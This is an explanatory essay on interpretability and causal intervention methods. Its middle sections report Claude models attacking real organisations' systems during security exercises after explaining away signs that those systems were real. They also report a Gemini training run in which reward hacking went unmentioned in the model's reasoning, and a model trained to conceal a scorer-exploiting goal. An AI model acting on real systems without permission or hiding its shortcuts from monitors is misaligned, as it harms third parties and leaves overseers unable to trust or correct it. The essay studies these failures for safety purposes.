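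The researchers tested this by changing the activity of the features for known and unknown answers. They could make the model answer as if it had information it lacked, or act as if it lacked information it had. Another team got similar results by steering the activations of a different chat model. Pushing them one way made the model invent details about unknown people and things it would otherwise have refused to discuss, and pushing them the other way made it refuse questions about known ones.

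This mechanism explains a kind of error that dividing facts into known and missing doesn't fully describe. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false answer when asked to name a paper by a particular researcher. The tracing suggests that it recognised the researcher's name, which suppressed the refusal even though it couldn't name a real paper. Correcting this false signal that the fact was available would make the model decline to answer, but it still wouldn't have the title.

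The interventions are good evidence that the signal can cause invented answers. They don't show how many false answers in everyday use have this cause, and the tracing method often failed to explain other behaviours satisfactorily. The second team also found that the steering disrupted attention heads that normally retrieve facts about the person or thing named. If the model misclassified a known name as unknown, it might therefore fail to retrieve a fact it holds, and the error would look the same as if it had never learned the fact.

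### Why models acted on real systems during security tests

Harmful actions are harder to explain, because a single failure can involve thousands of steps. In a report of 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which test hacking ability by hiding a piece of information on a practice machine. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available.

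Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, largely because the models had regularly written in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which also added a fourth incident. The company acknowledged that its first report had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

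At least five explanations could account for a model attacking a real system in these circumstances:

- **Honest mistake:** the model couldn't tell from the evidence that the system was real.
- **Biased reading:** it could have recognised the evidence, but explained it away so that it could continue the task.
- **Indifference:** it would have continued whether the system was real or not.
- **Hidden doubt:** its internal state registered that the system was real while its text called it simulated.
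- **Assumed permission:** it recognised a real system but treated it as part of the exercise.

To choose between the possible explanations, Anthropic edited the transcripts, restarted the models from the edited point and counted how often the models carried on. These edits work like discriminating inputs.

| Model | Edit | What Anthropic measured | Without edit | With edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
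| Claude Mythos 5 | More signs that the system is real | Took the harmful action | about 45% | about 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Record showing a long-established business | Acted on the real site | about 69% | about 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Notice on the site forbidding access | Acted on the real site | about 69% | about 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Operator's note forbidding access | Acted on the real site | about 69% | 0% |
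| Internal research model | Real company's name made fictional | Stopped within ten turns | 5.5% | 0% |

The results suggest different causes in different models. Opus 4.7 had already written that the site was real, so further proof made no difference, but telling it that it lacked permission changed its behavior. This is consistent with the model having assumed it had permission. The research model never stopped when the company looked fictional. It always stopped when the team made its reasoning begin with a statement that the system was real, compared with 14% of the time after a neutral opening. Its actions therefore depended on whether it treated the system as real, which is evidence against indifference as the cause.

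Mythos 5 is the most difficult case. At the point shown in the table, with the extra signs, it wrote that the system might be real about 88% of the time, up from about 11%, yet it took the harmful action just as often. An honest mistake doesn't explain that well. Complete indifference doesn't fit either, because a line stating clearly that the host was on the public internet always stopped it from continuing by the same route, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated alternative. A model that would continue unless it was nearly certain of doing harm would behave this way, and Anthropic calls the behaviour reckless.

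#### Evidence for biased reading

Anthropic also showed each piece of evidence from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly described incoming evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise that the evidence was real, but something about the context stopped it from doing so.

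That context included the instruction that there was no internet access, which a careful reader would give some weight. Suppose a reader starts with a one in 1,000 chance that the internet is real, and each new output is four times as likely on a real internet as on a simulated one. After one output the chance is still only 0.4%, but after ten independent outputs it is about 99.9%. Given the instruction, Mythos 5's interpretation of any single output is much easier to excuse than the same interpretation over hundreds of actions.

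The model's answers also changed during the run. The team paused the transcript at different points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it settled on its plan, up to about 88% of answers acknowledged that they might, but almost none did by the time it carried the plan out. Such answers are weak evidence of what the model registered, because acknowledgements of harm rose from 13% to 27% when the team described the question as private.

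Momentum may be part of the explanation. Reminding Mythos 5 which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before the next step, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it analysed in depth.

#### What the internal measurements added

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the models' text and actions. The internal measurements mainly concern hidden doubt. One tool compares activations with those that usually come before a given word. It detected signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched sample. Another tool translates activations into paragraphs of text, which showed signs of "this is real" for 44 of the 234 actions in which the model explicitly called its environment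 simulated.

Anthropic treats these results as only weakly suggestive and inconclusive on their own. The translation tool can invent things, and 44 out of 234 is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool would produce the same phrase for a model with no doubts. Like probes, both tools may also pick up information that doesn't affect the model's actions, and nobody changed the apparent doubt to see whether the actions changed with it.

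The tool produced phrases about "building a justification for continuing", but Anthropic pointed out that these may only have described the text the model was writing, which argued that the model's surroundings were simulated. The evidence that the model read in a biased way therefore comes mostly from its behaviour, and the evidence that it had hidden doubts remains weak.

### Few incidents and no control group

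Four incidents, covering seven runs, can't show how common these failures are or how one model compares with another. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's caution in July that the incidents "were not part of a controlled, experimental comparison". The cases also became known because something went wrong. The first search covered about 141,000 runs but missed the set that contained the fourth incident. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other incidents of similar or worse severity.

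A single run can be misleading even about the model that produced it. The research model eventually recognised a real company and stopped unprompted, which the July report called the behaviour Anthropic most wanted to see. When the team replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been luck. Comparisons between models also depend on which incident the team replays. Claude Opus 5, a newer model, stopped every time at the chosen point in the Mythos 5 transcript but almost never at the chosen point in the research model's transcript.

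Anthropic built simulated versions of the exercise to make up for the lack of controls. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates may not carry over to real systems, because a model that concluded its surroundings were simulated was right in these tests but had been wrong in the incidents.

In a better-controlled experiment, Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's training and trained it further with more exercises that teach appropriate limits, such as accepting that a task is impossible. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the resulting model averaged about 2.8 in simulated tests, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This supports the claim that training affects the bias, but doesn't identify what originally caused it.

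Anthropic was also assessing its own models, often using other language models to grade the results, and its staff couldn't check every grade by hand. It did replace its first explanation with a less flattering one, which counts somewhat in its favour. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its interpretation of the text, but they can't repeat the internal measurements without the model's activations. Anthropic also signed an agreement giving METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for a separate investigation.

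### When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts

Much of the incident analysis relied on written reasoning, which training can make less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The shortcuts are a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended.

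Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that over the course of training, the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. Meanwhile, terms connected with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, so someone who monitored only the reasoning might have concluded that the problem was going away.

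The first two figures alone don't show whether the model hacked more or less, because the 61% refers to words rather than hacks, and the silent share is a proportion of however many hacks remained. The table starts with 100 hacks and shows what the change in the silent share would imply under three assumptions about the rest.

| Assumption | Total hacks | Mentioned | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 100 | 89 | 11 |
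| Mentioned hacks fell by 61% | 54 | 35 | 20 |
| Total stayed the same | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| Total rose by 26% | 126 | 80 | 46 |

In all three cases, a monitor reading the reasoning would have seen fewer hacks while the number of silent hacks rose, whether total hacking fell by nearly half or rose by a quarter. Total hacks would have had to fall by about 69% to keep the number of silent hacks from rising. The evidence that hacking didn't fall comes from the solutions, but the 26% measures features associated with hacking rather than confirmed hacks.

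Unlike the security incidents, this case has something close to a control. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. However, the evidence comes from one pair of runs assessed by the developer, and the affected run was small and not part of any production model.

A model's reasoning may fail to mention a hack for at least two reasons. The model may still work out the shortcut but leave it out of its reasoning, or it may have learned to take the shortcut without working anything out. Either way, the hack goes unmentioned, so telling the two apart would require measurements inside the model.

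An earlier experiment shows how measuring a model's internal features could help. Researchers trained a model to exploit known faults in the systems that score its answers, and penalised it for mentioning those faults. The model learned not to reveal this goal when asked about it, but a feature representing the faults was active in all 100 short conversations they tested. One fault was that the scoring systems gave higher scores to poems followed by an extra rhyme about the poem. Suppressing the related features cut the probability that the model would add such a rhyme from about 48% to 12%. The researchers had built the model themselves and knew what to look for, a considerable advantage over someone investigating an unexpected failure.

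Ignoring the written reasoning isn't a reliable solution either. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's claims that everything was simulated, and about 50% when the team removed the reasoning. But the monitor caught the research model's incident probably only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it.

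## What patching and ablation leave undecided

Interventions inside a model can rule out explanations that are consistent with its behaviour. Patching did this for how models retrieve items from lists, because each candidate mechanism predicted a different answer. But an intervention can't distinguish between explanations that all predict its result correctly, and there may be many of these.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

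*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counts how many survive by training a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The paper tries two strategies common in the field.

The "where-then-what" strategy finds a circuit and then interprets it. The researchers removed everything outside a candidate circuit and called the circuit perfect if what remained still computed XOR without error. They found 85 perfect circuits. They then looked for ways to assign each unit a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that could describe its activity and fit the gates of the units feeding into it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such assignments each, or about 45,500 in total.

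The "what-then-where" strategy starts with an algorithm and searches for units that behave like its variables under patching. A test of only two algorithms found 159 perfect mappings, meaning assignments of variables to units for which every patch gave the predicted output. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so patching couldn't show which one the network used or which units carried it out.

The 159 mappings are the better measure of what patching leaves open. The gate descriptions only had to match the units' activity in ordinary runs, and a patch can rule out some descriptions of that kind. Suppose a network has inputs *A* and *B* and two hidden units:

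- *u*₁ = *A* + *B*
- *u*₂ = *A* + *B* − 0.5, or 0 if that is negative

It calculates 3*u*₁ − 4*u*₂ and answers 1 if the result is above 0.5.

| Input | *u*₁ | *u*₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

We could call *u*₁ "OR" because it is above 0 whenever either input is 1, and *u*₂ "AND" because it is above 1 only when both inputs are 1. With different cut-offs, we could call *u*₁ "AND" and *u*₂ "OR". Under either labelling, the network answers 1 when OR is true and AND is false. If we copy *u*₁ from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1), the result is 3 × 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 4, so the network answers 1. The first labelling predicts this, because OR is true in the donor run and AND is false in the base run. The second predicts 0, so the patch rules it out.

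### Two accounts that pass every patch

Patching can't distinguish between two incompatible explanations of a slightly different network. Its hidden units are *h*₁ = *A*, *h*₂ = *B* and *h*₃, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The network calculates *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 2*h*₃ and again outputs 1 if the result is above 0.5.

In the OR/AND account, the hidden layer works out whether either input is 1 and whether both are. In the one-sided account, it works out whether only *A* is 1 and whether only *B* is 1. The hidden units contain all four quantities:

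$$\text{OR} = h_1 + h_2 - h_3, \qquad \text{AND} = h_3$$

$$\text{only } A = h_1 - h_3, \qquad \text{only } B = h_2 - h_3$$

The network's result equals OR minus AND, but it also equals "only *A*" plus "only *B*". An experimenter can patch any of these quantities by adjusting the units so that it takes the donor's value while the account's other quantity stays the same. (Three units need a third quantity to fix their values. The OR/AND account also holds *h*₁ constant, and the one-sided account holds *h*₃ constant.)

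With (1, 1) as the base input and (1, 0) as the donor input, the patches work like this:

| Account | Patch | Hidden units afterwards | Predicted answer | Actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR/AND | AND goes from 1 to 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| One-sided | "Only *A*" goes from 0 to 1 | (2, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Both accounts make correct predictions for all 16 pairs of base and donor inputs, whichever of their quantities the experimenter patches. Under each account, some patches also put the network in a state that no input produces, so this problem is not a reason to prefer either one. The second patch sets *h*₁ to 2, which never happens in an ordinary run. Under the OR/AND account, patching AND from (1, 1) into (0, 0) sets the units to (0, 1, 1), which never happens either.

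An experimenter could reject both accounts by requiring every variable to have its own unit. That rule would be hard to justify in general, since language models often spread a quantity across many units, as they do with numbers. It also wouldn't guarantee a single answer, because the 159 mappings in the XOR experiment all used whole units or groups of them.

### Larger networks and several tasks

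Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. The circuit figures are undercounts, because listing the densest circuits would have taken too long. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit description.

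The researchers report that they also couldn't single out one explanation in their experiments by choosing the simplest, and they question whether one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

Training networks on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations per gate, but adding a fifth and sixth made no significant difference. The researchers had expected a decrease because a network with more to compute should use its units more efficiently, leaving less spare capacity for alternative explanations. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, which might reduce the ambiguity, but they also have vastly more components, which might increase it. Nobody can list all the explanations of a large model to see which effect is stronger.

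### Backup components

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant. Suppose one attention head adds 3 to the logit of the right answer, and another adds 2.5 only when the first is missing. Removing the first head lowers the logit by just 0.5, and removing the second has no effect. Removing both lowers it by 3.

When GPT-2 small has to name who received the drink from John, three heads do most of the copying of the right name. Earlier research had identified eight backup heads, which become more important when those three are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked all the model's heads except the main three by the effect of removing each one alone. This ranking placed a backup head above a non-backup head only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a random ranking. The figure rose to 94% when the paper instead ranked heads by how much their importance grew after the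 main three were removed. This second method works well if the experimenter already knows the main heads.

Several components can jointly compensate for an ablation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that when ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the network made up for 0.97 logits of the loss. Changes in the contributions of other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51 logits of this. The paper separately counts the heads that normally lower the answer's score but lower it less when the signal they respond to disappears.

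*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) questions whether "self-repair" is the right description. It presents evidence that some heads already oppose the main heads in the intact model. A head that does this will oppose the answer less when the main heads are removed, so the output will fall less than expected. The size of that fall can't show whether one head began supporting the answer or another began opposing it less.

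Accuracy can therefore stay the same after an ablation either because the network never used the component or because something else replaced it. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) used patching to investigate this in versions of GPT-2 small trained to reason through hidden states instead of written words. When they removed these hidden steps from one model, its accuracy on a task about paths through a graph barely changed, from 98.0% to 97.8%. They then gave the model a different prompt and copied in the hidden steps from the original run. This did nothing to restore the original answer, whereas copying activations from the original prompt restored it well. So the model probably wasn't relying on the hidden steps for this task even when they were present.

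### Patches that activate dormant pathways

Patching can also produce an effect through a route the network doesn't normally use. The risk is greatest when researchers patch a direction instead of whole components, where a direction is a weighted combination of many units. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a popular method, learns the direction by adjusting the weights in this combination until patching it changes the output as a candidate algorithm predicts.

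Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input *x* to its output:

- *h*₁ = *x*, but the output ignores this unit.
- *h*₂ = 0 for every input, although changing it would change the output.
- *h*₃ = *x*, and this unit carries the signal.

The output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃. With a base input of 1 and a donor input of 5, patching *h*₃ changes the output to 5, as it should. Patching a direction that gives equal weight to *h*₁ and *h*₂ has the same effect, even though *h*₃, the unit that carries the signal, stays at 1. The two runs differ along this direction only because *h*₁ differs, but the patch splits the difference of 4 equally between *h*₁ and *h*₂. They go from (1, 0) to (3, 2), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

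Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They used DAS to search an MLP layer for information about the order of the names, although an earlier study had found that this layer contributed little. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, with 100% meaning that the patch removed the preference completely.

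| Patched in the MLP layer | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction that can affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |

Patching the learned direction had a large effect, even though patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of that effect depended on a disconnected part of the direction, which does nothing when patched alone, just as *h*₁ does nothing alone in the small network. Makelov and colleagues concluded that DAS had activated a dormant pathway. They don't reject DAS entirely, because they also found a learned direction elsewhere in the model that kept nearly all of its effect without its disconnected part.

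Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that the test also rejects genuine directions. In the small network, the output weights cancel part of *h*₃. Without that part, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the original effect, so the test would reject the one unit that everyone agrees carries the signal. They also considered 4.2% of answers too few to count as finding any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component needn't change the answer when several contribute to it.

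The objection about *h*₃ is a good reason not to use this test as an automatic detector, but the original worry remains because both patches still produce a 5 in the small network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a change of coordinates in that network would swap the roles of the genuine and illusory directions, much as the XOR network allows two sets of variables. They argue that in GPT-2 such a change would have to mix separate components of the model.

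In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) provide a more general check. They prove that if a state is split into parts at right angles to one another, the effects of patching the parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only if patching the rest moves the output back. For the MLP layer in the table, this implies that the rest of the layer contributed about −55%.

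In one test on film reviews, distributed alignment search (DAS) learned a direction just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B, and patching it moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Much of the excess comes from the usual DAS training objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the input, and across fourteen models the effect of patching came close to that target. A larger effect is therefore not evidence that a learned direction isolates a concept better.

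### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

An alignment map is a reversible translation from a network's activity into an algorithm's variables. DAS uses a linear map, which allows only weighted sums of units. The basic definition of implementing an algorithm doesn't require the map to be linear, and in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens without that restriction.

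They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network then matches any algorithm. Roughly, if every input produces a different hidden state, the state identifies the input, so a sufficiently flexible map can compute the algorithm's variable from it. If every possible output also has a hidden state that produces it, the map can select a state that gives the output the algorithm predicts. The map can therefore perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

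Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps on untrained language models with random weights. On the task with Mary and John, the patches matched the algorithm 100% of the time. The maps could also align the algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. Simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed, so a map's simplicity may be informative, but there is no principled rule for how much complexity to allow.

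Restricting maps to linear ones avoids this result, but it could miss quantities that a network stores in a non-linear form. It also doesn't exclude every false match. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that correctly uses a subject's number to choose between "is" and "are". The model's activity also records whether the subject is a man or a woman, which has no influence on the verb. A linear map can combine the direction that records gender with the one that controls the verb. Patching from a sentence about a woman into one about a man may then change "is" to "are", as if gender determined the verb. The paper also reports false features of this general kind in trained models, for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

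*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same search on a network with random weights as a control. If the search succeeds there too, success on the trained network means little. This would expose the most flexible maps, but probably not the false gender feature, because a random network is unlikely to have a direction that determines the choice between "is" and "are". The model's ordinary behaviour would immediately rule out the gender feature, since the model writes "is" after "the woman".

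### Estimating patches from gradients

All these problems arise even when researchers run every patch exactly. In large models, they often use attribution patching instead, which estimates the effects of many patches at once. It multiplies the change in each component's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a very small change in that activation. The estimate assumes that this rate stays constant across the full change.

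If the output is *a*² and a patch raises *a* from 1 to 3, the output changes by 9 − 1 = 8. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient at *a* = 1, which is 2, by the change in *a*, which is also 2, and so estimates a change of 4. A second-order correction accounts for the curvature and adds the missing 4.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured these errors in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread in true effects, depending on the model and task. In GPT-2 small, one head that helps detect repeated names ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by estimated effect, so a researcher who kept only the 20 heads with the highest estimates would have left it out of the circuit.

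Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the patch, not to the patched component's own curvature. Their second-order correction moved the missing head up to 12th. A single correction can overshoot when the patch is large. On the name task in Pythia-410M, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, while splitting the patch into five smaller steps reduced it to 18%. These errors are easier to deal with than non-uniqueness, because researchers can run exact patches on the components that matter most to their conclusion.

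### Whether an explanation has to be unique

A pragmatic reply to the counting results is that an explanation need not be unique to be useful, as long as it predicts what a network will do and how to change that behavior. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* compares this with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe a system differently but make identical predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by some of the same researchers, also takes a pragmatic view but adds that explanations should come with measures of uncertainty and should beat meaningful alternatives.

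The reply is convincing for the three-unit XOR network. The OR/AND and one-sided accounts both correctly predict the effect of every patch to the hidden layer, so someone who needs only those predictions can use either account.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the reply fails when people use an explanation outside the conditions in which it was tested. Two explanations can agree on every test prompt and disagree on others. *Position* cites edits that change a fact in a model but stop working when someone paraphrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of data. Success on a test task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail at the real goal, and deciding whether it does is again the problem of identifiability.

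Joshi and colleagues also object to how researchers describe their results. Patching can show that a set of components is enough to change an answer, but researchers may then call that set *the* mechanism. In a sample of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half used words that could imply more than the method had established. They acknowledge that some of this wording may be convention.

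Their argument is strongest for safety, where the important inputs are often untested. But it doesn't require a unique explanation of everything a network does. Someone who wants to know whether an edit will still work on paraphrased inputs only needs the remaining explanations to agree about those inputs.

### Testing narrower claims

Researchers can establish a claim that several explanations share without choosing between them. For example, "at most three heads are enough to carry the answer" is true if one set of three works, even if other sets do too.

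Such a claim must still state the conditions it covers. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that a patching score is an average over a particular population of inputs and interventions. An explanation that scores well when experimenters swap a tenth of its variables at a time may score worse when they swap half. The score also depends on which cases are sampled. By a standard formula that Asiaee gives, about 740 interventions are enough to estimate a success rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Estimating it to within half a percentage point takes about 74,000, although methods that adjust to the variation in the data can need far fewer.

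He and colleagues tested narrow claims of this kind in seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. They used three tasks: the Mary and John task, naming a country's capital, and answering multiple-choice questions. They first searched for small sets of attention heads to test. Before the main test, they recorded each claim, such as "at most two heads are enough to change the answer in over 90% of cases", and predicted how many interventions it would take to establish. They then patched the heads on newly drawn pairs of prompts until the evidence was strong enough to limit the risk of a false claim to 5%.

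They certified 220 of the 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. Every certified set also passed on a separate sample. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range 89% of the time, so researchers can estimate beforehand whether testing a claim is practical. That number depends on *D*\*, the information distance between the true mechanism and the mechanisms that would make the claim false.

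Researchers usually measure a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and accept the claim if the rate is above a threshold. He and colleagues checked how often this goes wrong in six GPT-2 models for which they knew the true success rates. When the true rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, a test on 100 prompts still accepted the claim 38% of the time, and a test on 2,000 prompts accepted it 16% of the time. Their method accepted none of these false claims in 3,600 attempts.

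Sampling error alone can explain a figure like 38%. A set of heads that works 89.5% of the time has a 39% chance of succeeding on more than 90 of 100 random prompts. An error of half a percentage point may not matter much for a rough estimate of how well a circuit works, but it matters more when a paper reports the size of the smallest circuit, as with the two GPT-2 models whose best pairs of heads barely passed the 90% threshold.

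Showing that no smaller circuit works takes much more computation than showing that a given circuit does. One working set of three heads proves that the smallest circuit has at most three, but proving that it has no fewer requires ruling out every individual head and every pair. In experiments by He and colleagues, ruling out all the individual heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all the pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. They established the exact size of the smallest circuit in six of the 16 combinations of model and task, but even in those six, more than one set of that size might work.

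## How to combine error patterns with interventions

Patches can separate candidate mechanisms that predict the same errors, but only if the experimenter has worked out what each one predicts. Errors and patches work best together in this order:

1. Write down the candidate mechanisms, including mixtures of them.
2. Work out which errors each candidate predicts and what each patch should do.
3. Look for discriminating inputs.
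4. Choose donor runs for which every candidate predicts a different output.
5. Patch runs that failed as well as runs that succeeded.
6. Use the surviving candidate to predict errors that nobody has looked for yet.

### Two candidates with the same error rate

Take an invented network that reads short stories in which people move a ball between a left box and a right box. It then has to name the box that holds the ball. It always gives the same answer to the same story, and it is wrong on 20% of stories. There are two candidates:

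- **A, the running record:** as it reads, the network keeps a record of where the ball is, and it answers from the copy of this record at the story's final full stop. On 20% of stories, a later step switches the answer to the wrong box.
- **B, the look-back:** the network uses no such record. When the question arrives, it searches the story for the last sentence that moves the ball. On 20% of stories it finds the wrong sentence and names the wrong box.

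Any given number of errors is equally likely under candidates A and B, so the likelihood ratio (the probability of the data under A divided by its probability under B) is 1 however many stories the experimenter tries.

The experimenter now patches the activations at the final full stop, using a donor story whose ball ends up in the other box. Under A, the record now points to the donor's box. The network names that box unless the base story is one of the 20% on which the later step switches the answer, so it names the donor's box with probability 0.8. Under B, the patch does nothing, and the network still makes its usual errors on 20% of stories. With only two boxes, each of those errors names the donor's box, so the probability is 0.2.

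Candidate A includes the record's location. If the network stored the record at a different word, this patch would have no effect, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that there was no record.

Suppose that seven of ten patches produce the donor's answer. Each success multiplies the odds for A by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each failure divides them by 4. The result is 4⁷/4³ = 4⁴, or 256 to 1 for A.

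If A is true, the average information per patch, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), is

$$0.8\ln 4 + 0.2\ln\tfrac{1}{4} = 0.6\ln 4 \approx 0.83$$

He and colleagues proved a lower bound on the average number of patches needed to reach a given error level. For an error level of 5%, the bound is ln 20/0.83, or about 3.6 patches.

### A mixture that fits slightly better

The network might also use both procedures. Suppose it answers from its record on five stories in six and looks back on the sixth. This mixture predicts 20% errors too, and it predicts the donor's answer with probability 5/6 × 0.8 + 1/6 × 0.2 = 0.7. Compared with A, the likelihood ratio for seven successes in ten is

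$$\frac{0.7^7 \times 0.3^3}{0.8^7 \times 0.2^3} \approx 1.3$$

The mixture fits slightly better than A. If the experimenter first thought all three candidates equally likely, the probabilities are now 57% for the mixture, 43% for A and 0.2% for B. The odds of 256 to 1 were strong evidence against B, but they did not show that A was correct, because they compared A only with B.

A real mixture may be more complicated than a weighted average. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the mechanisms language models use to retrieve items from lists affect one another. The lexical mechanism had more influence when it pointed near the positional mechanism's target, and less when it pointed near the reflexive mechanism's target. Measuring each mechanism alone and adding up the results would have missed this.

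### Better inputs and better donors

A story that ends "Ben moves the ball to the other box" helps distinguish A from B. A network with a running record can update it as usual and should still be wrong 20% of the time. A network that looks back finds a sentence that doesn't name a box, so it has to guess and should be wrong half the time. Favouring A over B at the 5% level would take at least 16 such stories on average. That is about four times as many trials as patching requires, but this test doesn't need access to the network's activations. It assumes that the network handles these stories as it handles the others.

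Using more boxes could make each patch more informative. With two boxes, an ordinary error under B looks like a successful patch. With five boxes and errors spread evenly over the four wrong ones, B predicts the donor's box only 5% of the time, while A still predicts it 80% of the time. Each patch then provides 2.08 nats instead of 0.83. Gur-Arieh and colleagues rearranged their donor lists for much the same reason, so that each of three mechanisms pointed to a different food.

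### Patching runs that failed

Successful patches can show that the network uses its record without explaining why it makes mistakes. In another version of A, nothing switches the answer, but the record is wrong on 20% of stories. This version also predicts that patching will produce the correct answer to the donor's story for 80% of random pairs, because 20% of the donors supply a wrong record.

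The experimenter can separate the two versions by sorting the runs according to whether the network answered correctly before any patch. Every donor in this table is a run the network got right.

| Base run | Ball in the donor story | Outcome measured | Late switch | Faulty record | Look-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | In the other box | Network names the donor's box | 100% | 100% | 0% |
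| Wrong | In the same box | Network now answers correctly | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Both rows are needed. Patching only the successful runs would leave both versions of the record possible, and patching only the failures couldn't distinguish a late switch from a look-back. The difference matters for repairs, as it did for the model that counted ten apples as eight.

### Choosing the next experiment

Suppose ten patches into failing runs repair none of them. That rules out the faulty record but not the mixture. Before running anything else, the experimenter should look again at the first ten patches, because A predicts which of them should fail as well as how many. Under A, the patch should produce the donor's answer on every story the network normally gets right and on none that it normally gets wrong. Under the mixture, each patch has a one in six chance of breaking this pattern. If all ten fit,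 they favour A by (6/5)¹⁰, or about 6 to 1, which reverses the small advantage the mixture had based on the total alone. If patches always worked perfectly, a single exception would rule A out.

The table compares possible next experiments. The last column shows the minimum average number of trials needed to reject A at the 5% level if the mixture were true. The last row allows for 2% of patches giving the wrong result for unrelated reasons.

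| Experiment | A predicts | Mixture predicts | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More ordinary stories | 20% errors | 20% errors | No number is enough |
| Stories with "the other box" | 20% errors | 25% errors | 406 |
| Patches, counting successes | 80% donor's box | 70% donor's box | 106 |
| Patches with five boxes, counting every answer | 80% donor's box, 5% base's | 67.5% donor's box, 17.5% base's | 29 |
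| Patches, checked against each story's normal answer | 98% fit the pattern | 82% fit the pattern | 12 |

The best experiment here uses errors and patches together, because it provides the most information for the resources it requires. The experimenter can use the normal answer under each explanation to work out what the patch should do.

No experiment can rule out every mixture. If A is true and patches work perfectly, 17 patches can reject a mixture that looks back on one story in six, but about 300 are needed to reject one that looks back on one story in 100. A sensible goal is to put an upper bound on how often the network looks back, rather than to show that it never does.

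### Predicting new errors

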